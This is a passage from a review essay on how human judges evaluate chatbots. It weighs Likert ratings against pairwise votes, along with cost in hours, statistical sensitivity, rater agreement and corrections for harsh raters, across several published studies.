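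The three hours of ratings also cover all three questions, while the votes answer only one. Covering all nine combinations of three contrasts and three questions took about 52 hours with per-turn votes and 54 with dialogue votes. The marks and ratings for all four chatbots took less than 18 hours and also allow comparisons between the three weaker versions. With 52 hours of rating, Smith and colleagues would have had about 200 ratings per chatbot instead of 68, enough to detect a gap of 0.28 points instead of 0.48. Researchers could also save time on votes by asking all three questions about each pair of chats, though a worker's first answer might influence the other two.

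Combining methods helped only a little. Smith and colleagues mixed one per-turn vote with every five dialogue votes on self-chats, and the resulting win rates necessarily fell between those of the two methods. Averaging the marks on individual replies with the final rating reached significance slightly sooner than the rating alone, and it required no extra data collection because both came from the same chat. The best average weighted the final rating five to ten times as heavily as the marks. Marks on later replies also predicted the rating better than marks on earlier ones, which suggests that raters give extra weight to the end of a conversation.

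### How much the results varied over time

Marks and ratings depended heavily on the day, perhaps because a different mix of workers was online. Smith and colleagues therefore had workers rate all four chatbots over the same period, so that daily shifts would affect every chatbot's scores similarly and leave the differences between them mostly unchanged. They collected the votes on several days over several weeks.

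Smith and colleagues also split the judgments into blocks of 45 minutes' work and measured how much the main model's win rate varied between blocks. The standard deviation was 6 to 9 points for dialogue votes on self-chats, 8 to 11 for per-turn votes, 12 to 14 for per-turn marks and 14 to 16 for Likert ratings. They counted the higher variation against Likert ratings.

Chance alone would produce most of this variation, however. In 45 minutes, workers cast about 40 dialogue votes but complete only about 12 rated chats. A win rate based on 40 votes has a standard error of up to 8 points. With ratings, the standard error is about 12 points if each chatbot has 12 ratings, and about 18 if the two chatbots share the 12. The ratings probably varied more because each block contained so few of them, not because raters were more erratic. Smith and colleagues give much the same explanation in an appendix,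 attributing the steadier results of the other methods mainly to the larger number of judgments per block.

### The Fraunhofer study of written answers

Li and colleagues presented pairwise comparison as the cheaper method, but Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025), in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, found that it was the most expensive of four methods. They tested single written answers, not conversations.

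Four language models each answered the question "Why are listening tests conducted?" 20 times, using a short passage from the institute's internal website. Popp and colleagues kept one of the best and one of the worst answers from each model, which made eight texts. They randomly assigned 20 people to four methods, five to each, and everyone judged the same eight texts under supervision in an office. Three groups judged honesty, comprehensibility and eight narrower qualities, such as correctness and fluency. The best-worst group judged only honesty and comprehensibility. The participants also wrote comments and gave interviews, which Popp and colleagues counted as a fifth and sixth method.

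| Method | Task | Minutes per person | Pay per person | People and cost to compare eight texts | People and cost to compare four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Score each text from 1 to 5 | 26 | €5.29 | 13, €69 | 32, €169 |
| Agreement | Say whether each text has the quality (yes, no or don't know) | 33 | €6.52 | 160, €1,044 | 382, €2,492 |
| Best-worst | Pick the best and worst of four texts | 38 | €7.65 | 153, €1,170 | 285, €2,179 |
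| Pairwise comparison | Pick the better of two texts | 61 | €12.28 | 187, €2,297 | 299, €3,673 |

Comparison took longer in total than rating because every participant in the pairwise group judged every pair. Eight texts form 28 pairs, so each person in that group answered 280 questions, while each person in the rating group gave 80 scores. Individual choices were faster, at about 13 seconds each, compared with 20 seconds per score. A study with more people could shorten the task by dividing the pairs among them.

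The total time each method needs is much less certain. Comparing eight texts in pairs supposedly takes 33 times as much total time as rating them, but the pairwise task took only 2.3 times as long per person. The rest of the difference comes from the number of people Popp and colleagues recommend, which is 187 for pairwise comparison and 13 for rating. They based these numbers on effect sizes from five people per method, and they report neither the effect sizes nor the tests they used. Recording only which text a person prefers, and not by how much, might raise the number of judgments needed by about half, but it can't explain a fourteenfold difference in people.

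The texts themselves make the figures of 187 people and 13 raters harder to believe. One of the worst answers consisted of a colon and the letters A to E, and it won none of its 35 comparisons on honesty. It doesn't take 187 people to tell that answer from a proper one. The five good texts (both of GPT-4's answers and the best one from each of the other three models) had mean scores between 3.90 and 4.22, too close together for 13 raters to rank them reliably.

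All four methods ranked GPT-4 first, mainly because its worst answer was almost as good as its best. The order of the other three models differed between methods. Llama 2, Mistral and Luminous were rated 2.89, 2.72 and 2.81, so close that five people could easily rank them differently a second time, even with the same method. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that their study is too small to compare the models. They also write that Mistral came last under every method, but their best-worst scores put it second.

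To check validity, Popp and colleagues correlated each method's results with an automatic measure of how closely the eight texts resembled a reference answer. The correlations for the overall scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.64, which they took as evidence that all four methods were valid. But they had used the same measure to select the worst answers, so any method that can tell sensible answers from nonsense would have passed this check.

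The interviews are more useful evidence of what the work is like. Three of the five people in the pairwise group found the work tedious or exhausting, and some participants began to skim texts they had already seen several times. All five complained about scrolling, which a better page layout could fix. Two said that texts in a similar style took longer to compare and were harder to choose between. If the same is true of chatbots, votes are slowest to collect for closely matched chatbots, which also need the most votes.

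## Experiments that judged the same material both ways

In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, the raters and the dialogue voters had different roles. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) removed this difference in *Don't Forget Your ABC's* by having workers from one pool read the same finished conversations and apply the same definitions, whether they were rating or choosing. The ratings yielded three times as many significant differences as the comparisons, whereas in the 2019 tournament the comparisons had done slightly better.

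### The Emory study

Finch and colleagues, at Emory University, had 46 students hold 100 conversations with each of four chatbots. The researchers had helped to build one of the four, Emora. Each side spoke about 15 times per conversation, compared with six in the experiment by Smith and colleagues. Finch and colleagues had dropped two other chatbots after a pilot in which they averaged 1.9 and 1.1 out of 5. Both could produce a sensible reply but couldn't keep a conversation going. One answered nearly everything with encouragement, such as "I am sure you will do great!" Dropping them made the test harder for both methods, because the remaining four were closer in quality.

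The workers came from SurgeHQ, an annotation company, which picked them for their good work on earlier projects. In the rating task, a worker read one conversation and scored it from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. In the comparison task, a worker read two conversations side by side and said which one better fitted the definition of each quality, or "neither" if they couldn't tell. Other workers rated each reply individually.

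Finch and colleagues evaluated four chatbots, which form six pairings. For each pairing, they had comparisons of 32 pairs of conversations. To match that sample size, they used the ratings of only 32 conversations per chatbot. The table shows in how many of the six pairings the two chatbots differed significantly at the 5% level.

| Quality | One rating per dialogue | Pairwise comparison | Ratings of every reply |
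|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Emotional understanding | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Engagingness | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Grammaticality | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Informativeness | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Proactivity | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Relevance | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Overall quality | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total, out of 48 | 18 | 6 | 26 |
| Hours of judging | 6.0 | 13.9 | 42.5 |

Comparisons didn't beat dialogue ratings on any quality, but the two methods tied on overall quality, which is often what a developer most wants to know. The ratings' lead shrinks at the stricter 1% significance level, where ratings detected eight differences and comparisons detected four.

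### What 32 votes can detect

Finch and colleagues used a sign test for the comparisons, the same coin-toss calculation as before, which normally leaves out ties. With 32 votes, a chatbot has to win at least 23 (72%) to reach significance at the 5% level, because a split of 22 to 10 just misses it (p = 0.0501). If eight workers answer "neither", it has to win at least 18 of the other 24.

Suppose two chatbots differ by 0.4 standard deviations, and a choice between them is as noisy as the difference between two ratings. A study would have about a 35% chance of finding the difference with 32 ratings of each chatbot, and about a 14% chance with 32 choices. This ratio of 2.5 to one is not far from the three to one in the Emory study, so the Emory result could have occurred even if people judge just as well when they read two conversations at once.

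The result counts against the idea that direct choices are far less noisy than score differences. If they had half the noise, comparisons would have had about a 55% chance of finding the same gap and should have outperformed the ratings.

Finch and colleagues also tested each pairing using only its own votes, although votes on other pairings are relevant. If Ash beats a third chatbot more often than Birch does, Ash is probably better than Birch. A Bradley-Terry model uses this indirect evidence. With four chatbots and equal numbers of votes, using it helps about as much as doubling the votes for each pairing, provided that one strength score describes each chatbot well. The model would have raised the 14% chance to about 43%.

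### Hours of work at Emory

Finch and colleagues give median times per dialogue of 2.8 minutes for ratings and 4.4 minutes for comparisons, but the second figure must be per pair. Their appendix estimates that the comparisons cost $289.68 at $20 an hour, which matches 200 pairs at 4.35 minutes each. At that speed, 400 single dialogues would have cost twice as much. Judging all 400 conversations once therefore takes 14.5 hours in pairs and 18.7 hours one at a time.

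In the equalised test, however, comparisons took more than twice as long as ratings. Each rated conversation counted in three pairings, so the test needed only 128 ratings but 192 paired comparisons. With only two chatbots, comparisons would be faster, since 32 pairs take 2.3 hours and 64 ratings take 3.0 hours.

The earlier threshold of about a fifth less noise assumed that a pair takes twice as long to judge as a single dialogue. At Emory it took only 1.55 times as long, which lowers the threshold to about 11%. If choices and ratings were equally noisy, detecting a gap of 0.4 standard deviations between two chatbots would take about 9.2 hours with ratings and 11.5 with comparisons. However, workers may have judged pairs faster partly by reading less carefully, which would add noise.

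Holding the conversations took more time than judging them with either method. The students spent a median of eight minutes on each conversation, or about 54 hours for all 400.

### Other differences from the 2019 tournament

Several other things could have helped the ratings, but Finch and colleagues didn't vary them one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. One is that the conversations were several times longer than those in the 2019 tournament. Someone comparing two of them has to remember about 60 messages while answering eight questions, and can easily forget a fault near the start of one by the end of the other.

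The workers were also better selected. Li and colleagues had screened only the voters, while Finch and colleagues at Emory gave both tasks to workers with a good record. The Emory team had also tried to recruit students and Mechanical Turk workers, but few students took part, and few Mechanical Turk workers passed the training for another of the study's tasks.

Voters in the 2019 study had to choose one of the two options, while those in the Emory study could answer "neither". Any voter with a slight preference who answered "neither" reduced the number of votes in an already very small sample. The difference in sample size may matter most, since each pairing in the 2019 study probably had at least 120 votes.

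### Marking behaviours one reply at a time

Finch and colleagues preferred their own method, ABC-Eval, to both ratings and comparisons. Annotators mark whether each of the chatbot's replies in a conversation shows a particular behaviour, such as contradicting itself, ignoring what the user just said or getting a fact wrong. The chatbot's score for a behaviour is the share of its replies that show it. The study tested 16 behaviours, divided into eight tasks so that nobody had to watch for more than four at once. In an early pilot with more behaviours per task, annotators had complained that there were too many to track, and their agreement was low.

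Workers trained on three specially written conversations for each task and saw an explanation of each mistake they made. They could do paid work on a task only if they made fewer than two or three mistakes, depending on the task, on the last conversation.

The 16 behaviours produced 53 significant differences out of a possible 96, about the same rate as ratings of every reply and well above the rate for dialogue ratings. But the test for the behaviours compares shares of replies, so it overstates the significance if it treats replies from the same conversation as independent.

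A sensitive measure also isn't necessarily an important one. Marking factual errors separated all six pairings, the best result in the study, yet measures of knowledge were generally poor predictors of how the students had rated their own conversations. Errors of common sense were among the strongest predictors but separated only two pairings.

To find out whether the measures overlapped, Finch and colleagues used stepwise regression. They started with a model that predicted the students' judgments of overall quality from all of a method's other measures. Then they removed the measures one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal worsened the predictions least. If engagingness and relevance rise and fall together, for example, removing one while keeping the other barely worsens them.

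Answers to the eight questions about a whole dialogue overlapped a lot, under both rating and comparison, perhaps because people were largely giving one general impression eight times. The 48 tests in the table are therefore far from independent. The behaviours overlapped less, and together they predicted the students' judgments best.

That extra detail takes time. Marking the behaviours that Finch and colleagues kept in the final version takes about 15 minutes per conversation, and rating every reply on all eight qualities takes 20. Including the eight minutes needed to hold each conversation, a developer could collect about 2.6 conversations and rate each as a whole in the time it takes to collect one and rate every reply in it. Finch and colleagues suggest that dialogue ratings may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality, and recommend ABC-Eval for finding out what a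 chatbot does wrong.

### Agreement and sensitivity

Many researchers favour pairwise comparison because two people judging the same material agree more when they compare than when they rate. But agreement is different from sensitivity, which is how well the judgments, taken together, separate the chatbots.

Suppose Ash and Birch are equally good overall, but each has some good conversations and some bad ones. Two careful judges could agree on the winner of all 50 pairs, with Ash winning 25. Judges can therefore agree perfectly even when neither chatbot is better.

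Now suppose each judge prefers Ash in a random 70% of pairs and Birch in the rest. Two judges will agree 58% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance for people who pick Ash that often, so their chance-corrected agreement is zero. Yet 49 votes are enough to detect Ash's lead with 80% power.

Higher agreement among the Emory workers did not mean that a method found more differences between the chatbots. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) reports the workers' chance-corrected agreement. Averaged over the eight qualities, it was 0.28 for ratings and 0.30 for comparisons, although the ratings had found three times as many differences. On grammaticality, workers agreed slightly more when comparing (0.22 against 0.13), but the comparisons found no differences and the ratings found three. On overall quality,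 they agreed clearly more when comparing (0.47 against 0.29), but each method found one difference. The agreement figures for single qualities are imprecise because only 54 pairs were judged twice.

Small groups of specialists can agree much more than this. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), experts compared 400 pairs of dialogues, choosing the system they would be more likely to use again, and their agreement was 0.83. The lead expert had spent more than a year working on user ratings for a team in Amazon's Alexa competition. The Likert ratings in that study came from users, so the high agreement may be due as much to who was judging as to the method.

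### Four groups of judges

The 2023 follow-up tested whether the results would change with different judges. Besides the 32 SurgeHQ workers, it used the judgments of the 46 students who had held the conversations, and it recruited three chatbot developers and eight students who only read the conversations. Neither recruited group judged all the material. The developers rated 177 conversations and compared 72 pairs.

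Different groups often disagreed about individual conversations. Agreement between groups other than the developers averaged 0.19 for both ratings and comparisons.

Finch and colleagues then looked at the gaps between chatbots, which matter more to a developer. For ratings, they measured each gap in standard deviations. If the students rated Ash 0.5 above Birch and the workers rated it 0.3 above, the two groups differ by 0.2. For comparisons, they used a similar measure based on each chatbot's win rate against the other three. The gaps varied less between groups for ratings than for comparisons. With the developers left out, the groups' rating gaps rarely differed by more than 0.2. Finch and colleagues therefore recommend ratings.

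Some of the instability of the comparisons is probably due to chance. There were about 200 choices and 400 ratings, and a choice doesn't record how much better one conversation was. If the votes were independent, the gaps from comparisons would vary roughly a fifth more than the gaps from ratings, even if every group had the same opinions. The two measures also aren't on exactly the same scale. The result is a reason to check comparisons with a second group of judges, but it doesn't show that people's preferences are less stable than their scores.

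The developers' judgments of individual conversations were the closest to those of the other groups, but their estimates of the gaps between chatbots were often the furthest away, by more than 0.4 for many qualities. Finch and colleagues suggest that the developers found larger gaps because they made more extreme judgments. The developers also agreed with one another more when comparing (0.75 on average) than when rating (0.50), though only 11 pairs and 25 conversations had two developers as judges.

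A study that used only these three people would have looked reliable and sensitive, but it would have measured the opinions of three people from one university project, each supplying about a third of the data. Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to find out what ordinary users think.

### Translations side by side

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge machine translations of the same passages in three ways. The translators marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two, with "about the same" as an option. The same three translators judged each passage in all three ways. Song and colleagues chose ten pairs of systems, most of them close in quality according to an automatic measure.

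| Method | Agreement, Chinese to English | Agreement, English to German | Significant differences, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation | 0.22 | 0.23 | 6 |
| Marking errors, side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 | 6 |
| Choosing the better translation | 0.24 | 0.24 | 8 |

Here too, one method had the highest agreement and another was the most sensitive. Marking errors side by side produced the highest agreement but no more significant differences than marking them one translation at a time. Simple choices between translations barely raised agreement but found the most significant differences, at about two thirds of the cost of marking errors in single translations. However, they found differences in eight of ten pairs against six, a gap that could easily be chance.

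The study also suggests why seeing a second translation helps. When two systems made the same mistake, translators who saw one translation at a time marked it identically in both only 27% of the time for Chinese and 45% for German. When they saw the translations side by side, the figures rose to 67% and 79%. A translator who misses a shared error in one text but marks it in the other records a difference between the systems that doesn't exist.

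Some of the improvement must have another cause, because consistency also rose between systems that the translators never saw together, from 27% to 47% and from 46% to 64%. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing made the translators more alert to errors in general. But the translators had marked single translations in 2023 and did the rest in 2024, so their added experience could also explain this rise.

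For chatbots, this benefit should be greatest when people compare two replies to the same message, as in per-turn votes. If both replies misread the user's question in the same way, a judge would penalise both or neither. Two whole conversations have few errors in common because they soon go in different directions. Translators using either side-by-side method also agreed most on the shortest passages, which fits the suspicion that the long conversations at Emory were hard to compare.

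The study can't show whether ratings or comparisons are better, because it collected no Likert ratings. Translators marked errors, and a formula turned the marks into scores by weighting each error by its type and severity. These scores are much finer than a five-point scale, so only about 7% of passages tied when translators marked one translation at a time, compared with 16% to 19% when they chose between translations.

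### Paintings, gestures and matters of taste

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 150 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Each specialist rated the 50 paintings of their own genre on a five-point scale, rested for two days, and then compared 612 pairs of the same paintings.

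The experts agreed more closely when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which measures how alike several people's rankings are on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings. But an expert's ranking from choices used about 24 comparisons of each painting, while the ranking from ratings used a single score for each. Zhao and colleagues also ran a fairer test by converting the ratings into choices and measuring agreement on the same pairs. Chance-corrected agreement was then 0.373 for direct choices and 0.306 for choices derived from ratings, a smaller lead that appeared in 12 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality.

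Some experts scored more harshly than others, a problem chatbot researchers also complain about, even though the experts could look at reference paintings for each score. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of paintings that an expert scored 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%.

The choices took about 108 hours in total and the ratings about seven. A pair took only slightly longer to judge than a single painting, but there were 12 times as many pairs. Zhao and colleagues could have used the extra time to collect many more ratings, and averaging ratings from more experts helped a good deal. One expert's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the ranking from all five, and three experts' ratings at 0.91. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the smaller groups were part of the five. Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation that the experts always made the choices second,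 when they already knew the paintings.

A chatbot study would probably gain less from comparison than the painters' study did, because judges can't take in a conversation at a glance. The experts were also ranking individual paintings, whereas a developer wants to know which chatbot is better across many conversations. Closer agreement between judges about each conversation helps with that only if their disagreement was a large part of the noise. If the conversations themselves vary a lot, the developer still needs many of them.

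*To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) found a result for computer-generated gestures similar to the one for paintings. People watched animated figures move their hands while speaking, and judged them more consistently in pairwise comparisons than on rating scales. Comparisons were also faster, taking 25 seconds instead of 31. The rankings from the two methods were only moderately correlated.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 18,750 ratings of single chatbot replies and 12,500 pairwise judgments, with 25 people judging each item. The 50 prompts were open-ended requests with no correct answer, such as one for a metaphor about time. People often disagreed widely under both methods. The study didn't test which method was more sensitive, but its data suggest that neither can remove disagreement that comes from differences in taste, as it would if half the public liked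 a flowery metaphor and half liked a plain one.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant features of style could sway four language models acting as judges in place of people. Another model rewrote the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. The new style reversed about 35% of pairwise choices but only 9% of the preferences implied by scores. In a separate test, where both answers followed the instructions equally well, the judges gave them the same score 85% to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. These percentages can't be applied to human votes, because people may be less easily distracted and the translators called far more ties than these models did.

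## Experiments that try to make rating scales more reliable

Most ratings in the studies so far were whole numbers on a four- or five-point scale, and researchers usually averaged them without adjusting for who gave them. When such ratings do badly, it may be because people are poor at scoring a chatbot with nothing to compare it to, in which case a better scale won't help much. Or people may judge well enough, but their judgments are obscured by the coarse scale and by differences in how harshly they rate. Several research groups have tried to remove both of these effects.

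### Correcting for harsh and generous raters

Kulikov and Miller proposed a correction called Bayesian calibration, which treats every score as a sum:

score = quality of the chatbot + bias of the rater + random noise

The bias and the noise each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. A program tries many combinations of qualities and biases and keeps those that fit the observed scores well. A chatbot's calibrated score is its average quality across these combinations.

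When a rater scores a chatbot below its true quality, the model attributes part of the difference to the rater's harshness and the rest to chance. If the score is two points too low in one conversation, the model attributes half of the difference to the rater. If the same thing happens in six conversations, it attributes six sevenths to the rater. The chatbots also have to share raters. If each chatbot had its own, a poor chatbot and a harsh group of raters would produce the same scores.

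Kulikov and Miller tested three ways for one chatbot to choose its words. Greedy search always picks the most likely next word, beam search tracks several candidate sentences at once, and iterative beam search repeats beam search to find more varied candidates. In 201 conversations, 41 workers scored the three versions of the chatbot, and human partners, from 1 to 4 and marked which exchanges were good.

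| Partner | Raw score | Calibrated score | Good exchanges, raw | Good exchanges, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 2.56 | 2.30 | 45% | 28% |
| Beam search | 2.67 | 2.70 | 58% | 44% |
| Iterative beam search | 2.80 | 2.67 | 58% | 45% |
| Human | 3.62 | 3.37 | 76% | 76% |

Calibration increased beam search's lead over greedy search from 0.11 to 0.40 points and reversed the order of the two kinds of beam search. But each calibrated score is uncertain by about a quarter of a point, so the reversal is not evidence that either kind is better, and even the 0.40-point lead could be due to chance. The raw average for greedy search has a standard error of only 0.14 points, but that doesn't account for the possibility that its raters were unusually generous. The drop in the share of good exchanges from 45% to 28% is so large that it must depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

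The same correction changed very little in the ConvAI2 competition. Dinan and colleagues report that calibration did not change the order of the systems, and that the final leaderboard shows the calibrated scores. Elsewhere in the paper, they list slightly different scores for the same systems. If those are the raw scores, calibration moved no system by more than 0.04 points. Each system had about twice as many ratings as in the earlier experiment, so differences in raters' harshness had probably averaged out.

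Calibration should matter more when each person rates only a few of the systems. In *Multi-Turn Beam Search for Neural Dialogue Modeling*, raters held 1,516 conversations with 29 versions of a chatbot, but each rater held fewer than five on average, so a harsh rater would lower the scores of only a few versions.

Kulikov and Miller's model assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 3 to 4. Rasch models, which come from educational testing, drop this assumption and estimate the size of each step along with each rater's severity. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses such a model to correct people's ratings of AI-written summaries. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses one to place nine language models on the same severity scale as human raters of hate speech. All nine were more likely than the median human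 rater to call a given comment hateful. Neither study covers dialogues.

### Sliders and standardised scores

Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, changed the scale, the correction and the screening of workers all at once. Their method has six steps:

1. A worker chats with six chatbots in random order, typing at least ten messages to each.
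2. One of the six is deliberately bad. It answers with random lines from old conversations, in which the researchers have replaced some of the words with words from other conversations.
3. After each chat, the worker responds to seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was fun/enjoyable", by moving a slider from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (100).
4. The researchers test whether the worker scored the bad chatbot significantly lower than the other five. If not, they discard the worker's ratings.
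5. They subtract the worker's mean from each score and divide by the worker's standard deviation.
6. They average the standardised scores for each chatbot, after reversing those for negative statements such as "repetitive".

To see what standardising does, suppose three people rate Ash, Birch and a third invented chatbot, Cedar.

| Rater | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Mean | Standard deviation | Standardised: Ash, Birch, Cedar |
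|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 10 | +1, 0, −1 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 10 | +1, 0, −1 |
| 3 | 50 | 90 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0, +1, −1 |
| Average | 60 | 66.7 | 33.3 | | | +0.67, +0.33, −1 |

Rater 2 gave Ash 40 points, which is 10 above that rater's mean of 30. Dividing by the standard deviation of 10 gives a standardised score of +1. Raters 1 and 2 are 50 points apart on every chatbot, but their standardised scores are identical.

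Birch has the highest raw average because rater 3's 40-point preference for it outweighs two 10-point preferences for Ash. Standardising the scores puts Ash first. This is an improvement if rater 3 just moves the slider further than other people do. But if rater 3 felt more strongly, standardising discards information about the strength of that preference, much as a vote does.

Standardised scores also depend on which chatbots a rater was assigned. An average chatbot looks good to someone who otherwise talked only to poor ones. Ji and colleagues tested ten chatbots and gave each worker five per task, so they relied on random assignment to even out these differences.

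They ran the experiment twice, with about 250 workers each time, and correlated the ten chatbots' scores in the two runs. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores rose and fell together perfectly.

| Measure | Correlation, standardised scores | Correlation, raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.969 | 0.959 |
| Fluent | 0.960 | 0.951 |
| Consistent | 0.899 | 0.880 |
| Repetitive | 0.936 | 0.945 |
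| Robotic | 0.646 | 0.783 |

The overall results were highly repeatable, but standardising the ratings contributed very little to this, and it made the results less repeatable on the question of whether the chatbot seemed robotic. With roughly 80 to 110 usable conversations per chatbot, differences between raters had largely averaged out, as they probably had in ConvAI2.

The chatbots also differed widely in quality, with raw overall scores from 29 to 52 in the first run, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Among the six best chatbots, the correlation between the runs falls to about 0.82. The same chatbot ranked first both times, but seven of the ten changed rank, none by more than two places.

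A developer comparing two versions of one chatbot should expect less stable results than the correlation of 0.969 between the two runs suggests. The top-scoring chatbot led a version of itself with a persona by 0.22 standard deviations in the first run but by 0.03 in the second. Ji and colleagues also tested every pair of chatbots for a significant difference at the 5% level, and the two runs agreed on 82% of pairs.

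The screening probably improved reliability more than the standardising did. Ratings from pairs of workers who passed and had done the same task most often correlated at 0.6 to 0.7, while ratings from workers who failed were close to random. A planted bad chatbot solves the screening problem that Li and colleagues raised in 2019, but the researchers discarded 30% of the conversations in the first run and 43% in the second.

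Ji and colleagues describe the method as cheap, at no more than $250 per run, but they paid roughly $1.50 an hour ($0.99 for six conversations that took about 40 minutes in all). The first run took about 200 person-hours, including the chats with the bad chatbot. At the $20 an hour that Finch and colleagues budgeted at Emory, it would have cost about $4,000.

Ji and colleagues didn't test a short scale alongside the slider, so their experiment can't show whether the longer range helped. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students each scored the same 150 items, 25 of them from MT-Bench, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The reliability of the students' average scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 respectively, so a wider range didn't improve reliability. But the students could use fractions on every scale, so the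 experiment didn't test the effect of rounding to whole numbers.

Much of that reliability came from averaging twelve students' ratings. On the MT-Bench items, the panel's reliability on the 0–5 scale was 0.899, which implies a reliability of about 0.43 for a single student.

### Anchors and rankings

*Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) compared four formats, with 40 workers each. The workers judged how readable and coherent single replies were in 50 Reddit conversations. In the two anchored formats, they saw a human reply with a number attached and scored three chatbots' replies relative to it. The number was always 100 in one of these formats and was calculated by an automatic formula in the other. In the best-worst format, workers ranked the replies.

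| Format | Consistency: readability, coherence | Absolute agreement: readability, coherence | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likert, 1 to 6 | 0.75, 0.83 | 0.59, 0.77 | 33 min |
| Anchored at 100 | 0.95, 0.92 | 0.95, 0.92 | 42.8 min |
| Anchored by formula | 0.83, 0.81 | 0.83, 0.81 | 43 min |
| Best-worst ranking | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.80 | 32.5 min |

Consistency measures how well raters agree when differences in their harshness are ignored, and absolute agreement includes those differences. Comparing the two gives an estimate of how much disagreement came from harshness. On the Likert scale, harshness caused about half of the disagreement over readability and a third of the disagreement over coherence. Correcting for it could therefore remove a good deal of noise from ordinary ratings, at least when different people rate different chatbots. Ranking removes harshness automatically, but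 it was no more consistent than the Likert scale.

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that continuous scales are more reliable. But their continuous scales also gave workers a reference reply to compare against, which may explain the improvement. Scores for readability and coherence correlated at 0.79 when workers were shown an anchor of 100, compared with 0.10 on the Likert scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that workers stayed close to the anchor. If so, the workers agreed more partly because they were all shown the same number, and they distinguished less between the two qualities.

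*Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested a slider without an anchor. Ten workers judged how positive each of 100 Amazon product reviews was, using a seven-point scale, a slider or a blank line they clicked on. Reliability for a single worker was 0.74 with both the seven-point scale and the slider, and 0.64 with the blank line. Average scores from the seven-point scale and the slider matched the reviewers' own star ratings equally well (0.881). The slider was the fastest of the three.

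Han and colleagues used repeated best-worst choices as a standard for judging the scales. Workers saw four reviews at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. An algorithm used these choices to sort the reviews into three groups, then split each group again, producing 27 ordered groups after three rounds. A single slider rating matched this order better than a single rating on either of the other scales. Han and colleagues recommend the slider because every extra round of choices adds to the cost.

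Han and colleagues then used the slider, but none of the other formats, to collect ratings of 8,000 chatbot and human replies to short conversations. Where three workers had rated the same reply, their scores correlated at only about 0.3. A review usually makes the writer's opinion fairly clear, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a reply is good, even when they rate it with a slider.

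### Scores from ordinary users

Correcting for harshness requires several ratings from each person, which researchers often can't get from the public. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* examined 3,608 conversations about films between Amazon customers and Gunrock, the chatbot that won the 2018 Alexa Prize. At the end of each conversation, the customer rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to talk to Gunrock again. Forty-four per cent gave a 5. An expert re-scored 50 of those conversations and gave 27 of them a 4 or less.

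In about a third of the study's 400 or so paired comparisons, the experts preferred the conversation that its user had scored lower.

| Gap between the two users' scores | Experts preferred the lower-scored conversation |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 45% |
| 2 points | 38% |
| 3 points | 22% |
| 4 points | 16% |

A one-point gap between two customers' scores therefore predicted the experts' choice little better than a coin toss. The customers weren't necessarily wrong, since they, unlike the experts, had taken part in the conversations. Part of each gap also comes from some customers scoring more generously than others.

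Enough noisy scores can still show which of two chatbots is better, according to the paper. The customers' scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so detecting a gap of 0.2 points would take about 760 ratings per chatbot. Paying for that many ratings would be expensive, but a company with thousands of users can collect them for free.

To recover information from the scores, the researchers also trained a language model to recognise similar conversations, then replaced each user's score with the average score of the 50 most similar conversations. A model trained on these averages agreed with the experts on 84% of 203 test pairs, compared with 73% for a model trained on the original scores. Much of the disagreement with the experts was therefore noise that averaging could remove. Dropping the scores that made predictions worse on a separate set of expert choices raised agreement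 to 89%.

### Tests against pairwise comparison

None of these studies tested a corrected or continuous scale against pairwise comparison of whole dialogues from different chatbots. Kulikov and Miller collected no choices between chatbots, and neither did Ji and colleagues. Santhanam and Shaikh compared scales with rankings, but only for single replies, and Han and colleagues did so only for product reviews. The Alexa study had scores and choices for the same whole dialogues, but the scores were uncorrected and came from different people than the choices did, and all the dialogues came from one chatbot. Smith and colleagues and the Emory team tested ratings directly against comparisons, but with ordinary five-point scales.

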